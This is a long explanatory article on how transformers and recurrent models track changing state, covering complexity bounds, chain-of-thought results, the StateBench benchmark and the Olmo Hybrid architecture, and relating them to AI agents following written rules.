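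The other experiments had consistent results. Li and colleagues found the same two mechanisms for three objects as for five, and no sign of the constant-depth shortcut that exists for three. One of Zhang and Li's models, trained on four objects for five million updates, stayed at least 75% accurate for only the first nine shuffles. Their model for an eight-state counter, where order doesn't matter, tracked the full state with 99.26% accuracy.

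In practice, the more important distinction seems to be whether the order of events matters. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers struggle with solvable tasks either because they can't express some TC0 solutions or because training doesn't find them. The shortcuts Liu and colleagues constructed make the second explanation more likely, at least for networks deep enough to implement them.

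Transformers can fail outside the training distribution even on tasks where order doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues found that their transformers made errors on parity when a sequence had an unusual number of 1s, even if its length was familiar. A model that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd must have learned the answer for each count. An LSTM doesn't have this problem because it only flips a bit for each 1.

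### How much data each length takes

A developer might try to avoid all this by training on every sequence length the model will have to handle. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data that would take. Their main task was adding numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The searches took more than 200,000 runs in total.

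With only the final answer as a label, a six-layer transformer needed 37 examples to learn parity for lengths up to 5 and 549 for lengths up to 10. It didn't learn parity for lengths up to 20, even with the largest training set. A one-layer LSTM needed 16, 21 and 64 examples for the same three ranges.

Labels at every step helped, but the transformer still needed far more sequences when their lengths varied. For addition modulo 5, it needed 9,200 sequences if all of them had length 20, and 2 million if their lengths ranged from 2 to 20. Only about one in 19 of the mixed sequences had the full length, which explains part of the gap. That alone would raise the number to about 175,000 (19 times 9,200), far short of 2 million. The LSTM needed 39 sequences of length 20 and 80 of mixed length.

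Ebrahimi and colleagues summarise this with a sharing factor, which is the total data needed to train a separate model for each length divided by the data needed to train one model for all lengths. A factor above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For transformers, the factor was about 1 or lower with every kind of label. It fell to 0.28 when the model wrote out the running totals after reading the whole input, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as the separate models combined. For LSTMs with labels at every step, the factor was far above 1. The experiments on five shuffled objects showed the same pattern.

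The name "induction bias" comes from the induction step in a mathematical proof. A recurrent model applies the same update at every step, so an example of length 5 also trains the update it will use at step 50. A transformer doesn't have to reuse a step this way. In the tree, for example, longer sequences need lookups over distances that never occur in short ones. At twice the training length, the transformers' accuracy was at most 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the LSTM trained with labels at every step was perfect on addition modulo 5.

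These were small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and Li and colleagues found that pretraining can affect which mechanism a model learns, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry over to large language models. The more general result, that training on short histories may do little to prepare a transformer for long ones, could well carry over.

### Does the theorem explain broken rules?

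Suppose five employees take turns being on call, and an agent may accept refund approvals only from whoever is on call at the time. If the log records "Alice and Carl traded shifts", the agent faces the cup problem. If it records "Carl is now on call", the agent needs only the latest entry. Most office systems probably record the result of a change rather than the swap, so few real rules have the structure the theorem requires.

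If a rule does have this structure, breaches caused by a tracking limit should depend on the number of trades since the log last named the person on call, and much less on the amount of unrelated text in between. Breaches should be rare up to some number of trades and then rise steeply, until the agent picks the right person about one time in five. Naming the person on call next to the request should eliminate these breaches.

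The theorem doesn't predict where the rise begins. A tree of modest depth can handle thousands of changes, so the theorem doesn't explain failures after a handful well. In the experiment by Rezaee and colleagues, for instance, GPT-3.5 dropped to chance after a single swap, which needs no composition. Gaps in training explain such early failures better. If they are the cause, the rise would begin where long histories become rare in the training data, well before the model runs out of layers.

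A good test would keep the length of the log and the final request fixed and vary only the number of trades, starting from zero. The file-system experiment comes close, because its background job flipped locks without announcing the result. But tracking flips is a parity problem, which has a one-layer shortcut, so the theorem wouldn't predict a failure there. Also, when the model didn't write out its reasoning, most of its violations involved locks with no new flips to track.

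## The same cups with the working written out

A person following the five cups with pen and paper could write down the order after each swap and forget everything before it. A transformer allowed to write text before answering can do the same, using one forward pass for each swap instead of one for all of them.

### One lookup and one update

Suppose a model has read the eight swaps from the previous section and now writes out the order after each one.

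| Step | Last order written | Swap to look up | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | C B A D E | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | C B E D A | 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| … | … | … | … |
| 8 | B E C A D | 2 and 4 | B A C E D |

Each step needs only the last written order and the next swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every update, and the eighth step is no harder than the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that each written result is fed back in at the first layer, so the number of successive updates can grow with the length of the text.

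Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can run any finite state machine by writing out each state as it goes, using n + 1 tokens for n events. At step k, the model can easily find the last state because it has just written it, but finding the k-th event is harder because the model has to pick it out from the whole list.

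In their construction, one attention head spreads its weight equally over a start marker and the tokens written so far. The marker carries a 1 and the other tokens carry a 0, so the head outputs 1/k, where k is the number of tokens including the marker. Each event gets a fraction for its position in the same way. The model turns each fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the fractions are equal, so the k-th event gets the highest score. A small network then looks up the new state.

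When the model looks up event 100, that event scores 1 and event 101 scores about 0.999999995. Ordinary attention gives every token some weight, so it would blend event 100 with its neighbours unless the network magnified the scores enormously. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume idealised attention, which gives weight only to the top-scoring tokens, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They also assume a slightly more flexible form of layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations. Trained models also have to find the right event, though they may do it in a better way.

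### How much power the written steps add

The gain depends on how much the model writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known results. The main ones for precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length are below.

| Tokens written for n events | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
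| About n | Every finite state machine, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps doesn't help. The number of possible texts of that length grows only polynomially with n, so a constant-depth circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written.

Li and colleagues proved a more general result for longer texts. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, by working out one gate per step. The five-cup problem needs a number of gates proportional to the number of swaps, so that many written steps are enough. Unlike Merrill and Sabharwal, they use fixed-precision numbers, but they allow a different network for each input length. Neither proof describes a deployed model exactly or shows that training would find the solution.

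### How many steps a model has to write

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, asked whether a model could write fewer steps. They studied transformers in which each attention head reads only one token. They found that, for any finite state machine, such a transformer needs either no written steps, as with latches and flip-flops, or a number at least proportional to the number of events, as with parity and the five cups.

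The proof supposes that a model writes far fewer tokens than there are events. One can then fix some of the events in advance so that they alone determine every written token and the answer. Changing the remaining events, which are still a large share of the total, has no effect. Such a model can't compute parity correctly, because changing any single bit changes the parity.

A model that can combine several swaps in a single pass could write down only every third or tenth order, and the number of written steps would still be proportional to the number of events. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded if they wrote only every second or third running total, but not if they skipped many more. Letting the models write a row of dots instead of running totals helped much less. Amiri and colleagues also proved that, for parity,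 even a polynomial number of dots isn't enough in their theoretical model, so the extra passes help little unless the model writes down intermediate results.

These are worst-case bounds for an idealised kind of attention. Ordinary attention can average over many tokens, which is why parity has the one-layer shortcut described earlier. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve such problems with far fewer written steps.

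### When training finds the procedure

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find the step-by-step procedure. Their model has one layer and no position encoding, and it learns from short worked solutions. It also solves problems much longer than those in training if exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. If many actions do, it only manages lengths up to a constant multiple of those in training, because some of its attention goes to irrelevant parts of the text.

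This suggests that a model tracking the cups should generalise further if it writes down the whole order, even when the question asks only where cup A is. Only one of the 120 shuffles turns one given order into another, but 24 of them move cup A from position 1 to position 3. Huang and colleagues didn't compare writing the whole order with writing only cup A's position. In their experiments, models generalised well when tracking a six-position dial but not when tracking a single object among five. For the harder, single-object case, they proved that a model can double the length it handles by training on its own solutions, and can repeat this up to the longest length in their setting.

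Developers often reward a model only for its final answer. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, using a task in which the model gets the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain containing that point. They proved that this reward alone teaches a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the links one at a time, if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Without such short examples, the model barely changes even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length. The proof also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward.

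An experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, to solve systems of equations gave similar results. The test used only problems at difficulty level 15. Training on that level alone gave 52.9% accuracy, while training on levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Training on levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though the test problems were harder than any the model had trained on. An agent that gets a single pass-or-fail score for each long session may struggle in the same way to learn to keep track of a state. Adding short sessions to its training would be an easy remedy to try.

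### State machines inside trained models

Li and colleagues used the five-object task to test whether written steps help only because they give the model more labels to learn from. They trained some transformers to write out the intermediate results and read them back, and gave others the same results as labels that they couldn't read back. Only the transformers that could read their own results solved the task well. Without chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions.

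Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied what such models learn on three tasks with 60 states each, including the even shuffles of five objects. For each length up to 100 events, they trained one-layer models on a million sequences. Among the transformers and their variants, only the one with chain of thought learned all three tasks at every length. It also handled events that had never appeared together in training, which an LSTM did not.

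Zhang and colleagues then examined how a 12-layer model computes the next state, and found that it had in effect learned the state machine's table. There are 3,600 pairs of a last state and a next event, and 60 of them lead to each new state. In the last layer, they could match 90% of the neurons to a particular new state, because those neurons responded mainly to the pairs that lead there. Prompts activated almost the same neurons when they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones when they led to different states. The separation averaged 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

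When Zhang and colleagues randomly left out some of the written states during training, probes could read the next three states at once from the model's activations. This is close to the limit Amiri and colleagues found for parity, about three updates per written step.

### How errors carry forward

When a model relies on the states it has written down, one wrong state can make every later one wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by planting wrong states in the written working. An error in the latest state reduced the accuracy of the next one to 1.7%, no better than guessing among 60 states, but errors further back made almost no difference. After training on examples with such errors, the model recovered the right next state 89.6% of the time, so models can be taught some self-correction.

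How long an error lasts depends on the state machine. Two different orders of the cups remain different after the same swap, so a wrong order stays wrong unless a later mistake cancels it. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the order after 500 swaps is right only about 61% of the time. On the frozen account, the next freeze or unfreeze erases any earlier mistake. At the same error rate, with a freeze or unfreeze every 20 events, the chance that the written state is wrong never rises above about 2%. A latch is worse in one respect, because a model that misses the only trigger will keep copying "not triggered" until the end.

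Steady accumulation is only one of the problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to 20 events and tested it on longer ones.

| Events | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences fully correct | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |

If errors had occurred at the same rate per step as at length 20, about 98.5% of the sequences with 30 events would still have been correct. Some part of the model's procedure must therefore have failed on sequences longer than those in training. It was plausibly the lookup of the next event, since the table of updates is the same at every length, but the experiment doesn't establish this. An LSTM got every sequence right. These results fit the finding by Ebrahimi and colleagues that transformers writing out running totals shared little of what they learned between lengths. Chain of thought removes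 the limit on depth, but the model still has to learn a lookup that works at every distance.

Tests of general-purpose models show the benefit of writing out the working and a problem with measuring that benefit. Rezaee and colleagues also tested models on scenarios in which three people swap the objects they are holding, and on others in which switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 70B after ten updates, with 50 trials each.

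| Task | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in hands | 24% | 62% |
| Lights in rooms | 68% | 98% |

The lights work like flip-flops and the objects like cups, so lasting errors would produce a gap like the one between 62% and 98%. But the prompts also differed. The worked example for the lights went through the switch presses one by one, while the one for the objects went straight to the answer with the words "Considering all the previous swaps". The model may therefore have done worse on the objects partly because the example didn't show it how to write down each state.

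GPT-4o scored at least 98% on both tasks whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning. But its answers grew longer as the number of updates rose, even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning (the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.91 when it did). Its high scores, including those on people standing in a line, therefore don't show that it can track these states in a single pass. These models are old, and the next section covers current ones on much longer sequences.

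### Choosing what to write down

All of these experiments specified from the start which state mattered and spelled out the effect of every event. A deployed agent has to work out for itself what to record, copy it correctly and use it when it acts. In the file-system experiment, many violations remained even with an accurate table of locks right before the command, which shows that the last step can fail even when the record is correct.

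Choosing what to record is hardest when a trigger looks irrelevant at first. Suppose a bank's agent isn't allowed to sell investment funds to customers who live abroad. Early in a conversation, a customer mentions a new flat in Lisbon while asking for a replacement card. The agent's notes might cover the card and the account's status but leave out Lisbon. When the customer asks an hour later to buy a fund, the notes are accurate but lack the fact that the rule depends on.

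A transformer can look back at the original message because it is still in the input, whereas a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory has to select what to keep as it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models already tend to look back when they answer directly. The models were given a description of seven boxes, followed by operations that added, removed or moved objects, and then asked what was in one box. Just before CodeLlama-13B answered, probes could detect whether a given object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for which of the seven boxes each object was in stayed below 30%. The model seems to have gathered the relevant information once the question appeared, without keeping a full record along the way.

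This helps in the case of the customer in Lisbon, because the agent doesn't need to have recognised the trigger when it appeared. But the question about the boxes named the box to look for, whereas a request to buy a fund doesn't mention where the customer lives. Only the rule connects the two, so the agent has to recall the rule and then search the conversation for anything relevant to it. Looking back can also cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that the models handled removals by suppressing the removed object's name in general. From this, the researchers predicted new kinds of error, which they then confirmed.

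The safest procedure is probably to write down, at each request, what the history implies about the state of each rule. For a latch like the one about living abroad, this takes one search. For a rule that depends on every event, like the one about traded shifts, the agent may have to replay the whole history. With 200 events and a decision after each, replaying takes 20,100 written updates (1 + 2 + … + 200), while keeping a running record takes 200. But a running record only works if the agent knew from the beginning what to write down.

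## StateBench: four grades of state tracking, tested on current models

*StateBench*, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, puts tracking a switch and tracking a row of shuffled cups on one scale with four grades. These tasks are hard to compare when researchers test them on different models at different lengths. The problems in each grade differ from those in the others only in the kind of update they use. The grades also help estimate how much state tracking a written rule requires.

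### Four kinds of update

Each of the four grades corresponds to a different way a program can change a variable. The last column gives the formal terms from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the paper that introduces StateBench.

| Grade | In a program | How to find the final value of x | Formal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | let x = 4 | Find the only value x ever had | r-trivial |
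| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Find the latest value | aperiodic |
| Self-update | x = x + 5 | Combine all updates since the last overwrite | soluble |
| Swap | x and y trade values | Follow the value through every variable that held it | general finite |

Each grade also allows the kinds of update above it, so a swap problem can contain overwrites.

Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which "John gave Mary the knife" just before a murder. This sentence names the object and its new holder, so it works like an overwrite. It would be a swap if John and Mary had exchanged coats with the knife in one of the pockets, because the reader would have to know who was wearing which coat before to work out who has the knife now.

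The grades come from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, by which any finite state machine can be broken into a chain of simpler parts, as in the shortcuts for three and four cups. Four kinds of part are enough: latches, flip-flops, counters that wrap around at a prime number, and sets of shuffles that can't be broken down further, such as the 60 even shuffles of five objects. A machine's grade depends on the hardest kind of part it needs.

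For example, the rule "close the chat after a second warning" needs two latches. The first warning sets one latch. If another warning arrives while that latch is set, it sets the second latch and the chat closes. More latches allow counting to any fixed number, so a fixed limit like this stays in the write-once grade. A count that restarts, as in "every third transfer", needs a wrap-around counter.

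### Which grades a transformer can cover

A transformer can imitate such a chain by giving each part its own layers, above those of the parts it reads from. StateBench proves this for an idealised transformer with growing precision, in which a flip-flop takes one layer and a wrap-around counter takes eight. Attention heads count how often each value has occurred, and later layers work out the remainder. The rule "every third transfer made outside read-only mode needs approval" would therefore take nine layers, however long the log is.

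This transformer can solve write-once, overwrite and self-update problems. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it can't solve every swap problem in a single pass. Less precise transformers can solve fewer problems, as the flip-flop results showed. Nobody has shown whether ordinary attention with growing precision can solve every self-update problem.

The overwrite grade also corresponds to linear temporal logic, which software engineers often use to write requirements. This logic adds operators such as "always", "until" and "since" to ordinary logic, and it can express a rule exactly when the rule needs at most overwrite-type memory. The frozen-account rule, for example, becomes "always, if there has been a freeze and no unfreeze since, make no transfer". The write-once grade corresponds to a weaker version of the logic that can express only whether something has happened before. Neither version can express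 "every third transfer", which needs an extra operator for counting in cycles.

### Sorting written rules by grade

StateBench doesn't include written policies. The table below applies StateBench's definitions to some typical rules, so the grades are inferences and not results that Ai2 reported.

| Rule | What the agent has to work out | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Once a user says they are a minor, never discuss gambling | Whether the user has ever said so | Write-once |
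| Check a customer's identity before disclosing an order | Whether a check has taken place | Write-once |
| Lock the account after three failed passwords | The number of failures, up to three | Write-once |
| Make no edits while read-only mode is on | The latest setting | Overwrite |
| Every third transfer needs approval | The number of transfers, counted in threes | Self-update |
| Only the holder of the safe key may open the safe, and staff keep exchanging keys | The combined effect of all exchanges | Swap |

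A small change in wording can move a rule to another grade. If the account locks only after three failed passwords in a row, each successful login resets the count, which makes tracking the count an overwrite problem.

A rule's grade depends as much on how the log is written as on the rule itself, as with the traded shifts. The rule about the safe drops to the overwrite grade if the log has entries such as "Carl now has the safe key", and the rule about edits rises to the self-update grade if the entries read only "mode changed".

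By this reasoning, few written policies need the swap grade. Most conditions in policies use words like "before", "after", "until", "while" and "unless", which temporal logic can express. Combining such rules doesn't raise the grade, since thirty modes are thirty flip-flops side by side. An exception to an exception doesn't raise it either, if each condition is write-once or overwrite. Limits on how often something may happen usually have a fixed maximum, so latches are enough. Some rules count in cycles, such as "inspect every tenth parcel", but they're unusual.

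Swap problems are more likely to come from the way organisations record events. If a log records that Carl takes over whatever Alice was responsible for, the agent has to know Alice's responsibilities at that moment, and she may have inherited them from someone else. Long chains of such handovers would need the hardest grade of state tracking. This argument is based on how people usually word policies, and a count of real policies and logs could change the conclusion.

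The grade also doesn't fully measure difficulty. A daily spending limit of £10,000 is formally a write-once problem if there are no refunds, because the total only rises and the machine can stop counting at the limit. But if amounts are in whole pounds, that machine has 10,001 states, and the agent still has to add correctly.

### Building matched problems

Each StateBench problem starts as a swap problem, which mixes swaps with writes of new values. The researchers then replaced the swaps to produce a version in each of the other grades. Suppose that variable a started at 8 and now holds 38, that c holds 10, and that the next step of a swap copies c into a. If numbers wrap around at 100, this step becomes:

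| Grade | Step | Value of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | a ← c | 10 |
| Self-update | a ← a + 72 | 10 |
| Overwrite | a ← 10 | 10 |
| Write-once | a ← 8 | 8 |

In the write-once version, every write to `a` repeats its first value. The four versions have the same variables and the same number of updates in the same places, so score differences between them should mostly reflect the kind of update. Each grade has 2,720 problems, with 11 to 64,000 updates.

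Some problems in the swap grade belong mathematically to the easier self-update grade. The swap problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and swaps among four or fewer are solvable, as with the cups. The limit that the S5 proof describes therefore doesn't explain a model's failures on problems with two or four variables.

### When every event matters

StateBench also measured sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. The median was 0.08 for write-once and overwrite problems, 0.76 for self-update problems and 0.75 for swap problems. This fits the theory that the number of steps that matter grows in proportion to sequence length for machines that need counters or shuffles, but more slowly for the others.

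Sensitivity affects how much harm a missed event does. Suppose an agent misses 1% of events at random. It loses track of whether a read-only mode is on only if it misses the latest change, so it has the right setting about 99% of the time. To apply "every third transfer needs approval" correctly after 100 transfers, it must have missed either none of them or a multiple of three. The chance of that is about 43%, not much better than the 33% from guessing among three possibilities.

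Among models that could learn swap problems at the training lengths, more sensitive problems were harder. Sorting the training data from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference, apart from a weak benefit for transformers with rotary position encoding.

To see whether such problems occur outside the benchmark, the researchers measured sensitivity in CruxEval, which tests whether models can work out what Python functions return. Sensitivity clustered at both extremes, and in many programs almost every step mattered. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* takes this as a sign that real code requires the harder grades.

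That's suggestive, but high sensitivity in a single program is weak evidence. The theory is about how sensitivity grows with length, and every line of a five-line program may matter for ordinary reasons. The sum of a list of prices is also sensitive to every price, yet a model can add the prices in any order.

### Small models trained on the task

In the first experiment, the researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000 updates. On the two easier grades, transformers learned problems of the training lengths but became unreliable on much longer ones, as described in the section on flip-flops.

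The architectures differed more clearly on the harder grades. On self-update problems, transformers failed beyond the training lengths, while recurrent models stayed accurate up to 64,000 updates. On swap problems, transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the lengths they had trained on. The recurrent models did, and the best of them stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths before getting worse.

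The theory can't explain all of this. The idealised transformer can solve self-update problems of any length, so the models' failure on them probably comes from the solutions that training finds, unless the models lacked the depth or precision. For swaps, combining 256 updates in a tree takes only about eight rounds. The training text gave the variables' values only at the end of each problem, and transformers learning to track five objects also had trouble when most labels were missing. Sparse feedback is therefore a plausible cause of the failure on swaps, alongside limited depth.

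### Pretrained models and the wording of the log

The second experiment tested models trained on ordinary text and code, not on StateBench. The largest were Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and a version of it that adds recurrent layers. The models had to pick the right final state from five options, so guessing would score 20%.

Both 7B models did well on write-once problems. On overwrite problems, they reached only about 90% accuracy, which dropped noticeably on texts longer than those in the main part of their training. On swap problems, every model, including the version with recurrent layers, performed at chance at every length.

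The models' chance-level scores on the shortest swap problems are more surprising than their failure on the longest. The shortest problems have about a dozen updates but only a few swaps, because each swap takes three updates, the first of which copies one value into a spare variable. Theorems about unlimited lengths don't explain failure after so few swaps. The models also seem to have had no opportunity to write out their working, which would have helped if they knew how to use it.

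Tang and colleagues found that models answering questions about boxes looked back only once the question appeared. This may explain the difference between overwrites and swaps. Finding the value of an overwritten variable takes one lookup. To find out who holds a key after several exchanges, a model has to find the holder's latest exchange, then the other person's latest exchange before that, and so on, with each lookup depending on the result of the previous one.

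The wording of the problem also made a large difference to accuracy. StateBench presents every problem in six formats, including program code, people moving between rooms, and cells in a spreadsheet. One format imitates RULER, an older benchmark that hides "magic numbers" in unrelated text. Small models scored close to 100% on write-once problems in the RULER format but close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions.

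Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes a blog, found the same effect in public models. It used 76 write-once problems, again with five options each.

| Model | RULER format | Spreadsheet format |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 88% |

The RULER versions were typically about twice as long, so text length doesn't explain the gap. The rerun was small, but the gap for the two smaller models is far too large to be chance. Write-once problems don't require tracking changes, so these models must have had trouble reading instructions like "Enter 98 in cell B1." An agent might break a rule for the same reason if its software writes terse, unfamiliar log entries. However, the gap shrinks quickly as models improve. The main results for pretrained models use each model's best format, so they are somewhat optimistic.

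### Four commercial models

The third experiment tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. The models had to write out the final state, so guessing would score close to zero. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems. Their accuracy on self-update and swap problems fell as the input grew, reaching chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

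*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* doesn't report how much reasoning the models did, how many tokens they could write or whether they had tools, even in its appendices, so the failures are difficult to interpret. A typical swap problem uses about 25 tokens per update and the longest use about 15, so problems of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contain very roughly 400 to 4,000 updates. A model that answered without writing out any steps would have to combine all of these updates in a single pass. If it instead wrote ten tokens per update, 4,000 updates would take 40,000 tokens, which might exceed its output limit.

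Even with enough room, a model that made a lasting mistake on 0.1% of updates would get the final state right only about 2% of the time after 4,000 updates. A model that scores near zero may therefore still handle each swap correctly 99.9% of the time, but nobody should rely on its answer after thousands of swaps. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a short program to apply the updates.

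For most written rules, the good results on write-once and overwrite problems matter more. They make it less likely that a current model breaks a read-only rule because it can't find the latest setting in a long text. But StateBench only requires models to report the state, and the file-system experiment showed that a model can report a lock correctly and still act as if it were open. The test is also too small to establish high reliability, since even a perfect score on all 2,720 problems in one grade would only rule out error rates above about 0.1%.

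### Checking plans whose actions depend on the state

The same differences appear in automated planning. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* trained small transformers to judge whether a plan was correct for a given starting situation and goal. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the test plans had 101 to 200. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

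One task used the puzzle Lights Out, a five-by-five grid in which pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. The goal is to turn all the lights off. The effect of a press depends on the current state, because it turns dark lights on and lit ones off. To know whether a light is on at the end, a model has to work out whether it was toggled an odd or even number of times, which is a self-update problem. On the longer plans, the transformers performed at chance.

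The researchers then rewrote the puzzle so that each action's name specified the current state of every light it would change. A corner light has two neighbours, so pressing it became eight different actions, one for each on/off combination of the three lights. The whole grid went from 25 actions to 512. The transformers judged the longer plans perfectly in this version, despite the much larger vocabulary.

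The rewritten version works because each action states which lights it turns on and which it turns off. In a valid plan, no action turns on a light that is already on, so counting is enough, as it is when freezes and unfreezes strictly alternate. The researchers proved that, under an idealised model of training, transformers can learn to check plans of any length if every action changes every fact it lists as an effect. The same is true if actions can make facts true but never false, the planning version of a latch.

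A task with coloured balls in bags tested whether that condition matters. Accuracy stayed high on longer plans when a colour could be added only if it was missing and removed only if it was present, but declined with length when redundant additions and removals were allowed. Both versions have overwrite-type memory, so transformers seem to learn only some tasks in that grade reliably. A mode may therefore be easier for an agent to track if the software rejects or leaves out commands that change nothing.

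*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* reports that 70% of the domains in one track of a 2023 planning competition already have the easier form. Its experiments only tested checking plans, and the results may not carry over to models that have to write them. Rewriting a task into the easier form also still requires tracking. To write "press the corner light, which is on, and its two neighbours, which are off", someone has to know the state of all three lights. In many deployed systems, the software that carries out the actions already has this information and could add it to the log.

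## Olmo Hybrid: a language model with recurrent layers added

If the transformer's architecture makes models lose track of a state, changing the architecture should reduce those errors. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with recurrent layers. Small models with this design track swaps almost perfectly after training on them. The full-size model learned faster from ordinary text than Olmo 3, but shows little sign of tracking states better.

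### What changed and what stayed the same

In Olmo 3, one layer in four can attend to the whole text, and the other three use a sliding window of the latest 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet and kept the full-attention layers. Any gain on long texts may therefore come partly from removing the 4,096-token limit on those layers.

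Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings. The hybrid has slightly more parameters (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion), and a later training stage used a slightly different data mix and a larger batch size. For a stricter comparison, the team also trained smaller models, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same optimizer settings.

### A memory that can erase and rewrite

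Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, designed the recurrent layer. Its memory is a matrix S, which works like a table that stores values under keys. From each token, the layer computes a key k (a list of numbers with length 1), a value v, and two numbers α and β between 0 and 1. It then updates the memory by the rule

S_t = α·S_{t−1}·(I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing.

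Suppose the key stands for an account and the value for its status. When the input includes "account 7 is frozen", the layer first multiplies the whole memory by α, which lets old entries fade. It then looks up the value stored under account 7's key, removes a share β of it, and adds the same share of the new value, "frozen". If α and β are both 1, the new status fully replaces the old one, and entries under unrelated keys don't change. If β is 0, the layer writes nothing. The layer can therefore act as a flip-flop for each account, which suits it to rules that depend on the latest setting.

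Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid has a fixed-size memory made up of 30 matrices of 96 by 192 numbers. Each matrix can store at most 96 keys without interference between them. When Merrill and colleagues trained a small model with only recurrent layers to recall one bit from a list of 128, it was right 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A hybrid model made no errors, because its attention layers could look up the original text.

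### Why the memory needs negative numbers

If the log records each change only as "freeze status changed", erasing and rewriting isn't enough, because the model must track whether the number of changes is odd or even, which is the parity problem. A memory of one number can solve this. It starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by −1 at each change and by 1 at every other event. For the events change, balance check, change, change, the memory becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1. A negative number means an odd number of changes, so an account that started open is now frozen.

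In a larger memory, an eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks the contents along some direction. In the original Gated DeltaNet, the eigenvalue along the key is α(1 − β), which is never negative. If a memory holds one number and its multiplier is never negative, repeating the same update can only move the number in one direction until it settles or grows too large to store, so the number can't alternate.

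Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this limit also holds for matrix memories like DeltaNet's. To overcome it, they doubled β in the erasing step, which lets the eigenvalue go down to −1. They trained DeltaNet, an earlier version without the fading step, on parity for sequences of up to 40 bits and tested it on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, doubling β raised its score from 0.017 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022.

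The proof assumes exact multiplication, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a way of rounding numbers that lets Gated DeltaNet track parity even without negative eigenvalues. This does not show whether training would find such a solution.

The same change lets the layer swap two entries. Suppose the memory holds 8 and 2, and the key picks out the difference between them. An eigenvalue of −1 turns the difference from 6 into −6 and leaves the sum at 10, so the memory now holds 2 and 8. The lowest eigenvalue in the original design is 0, which removes the difference and leaves 5 and 5, so the memory no longer records which entry was larger.

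One layer can therefore follow the five cups if each event is a single swap, and a one-layer DeltaNet learned to do this in experiments by Grazzi and colleagues. When each event could be any shuffle of the cups, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. A shuffle of five cups can take up to four swaps, and one layer can make only one swap per token. Writing each shuffle as four tokens let a five-layer model follow about 50 shuffles.

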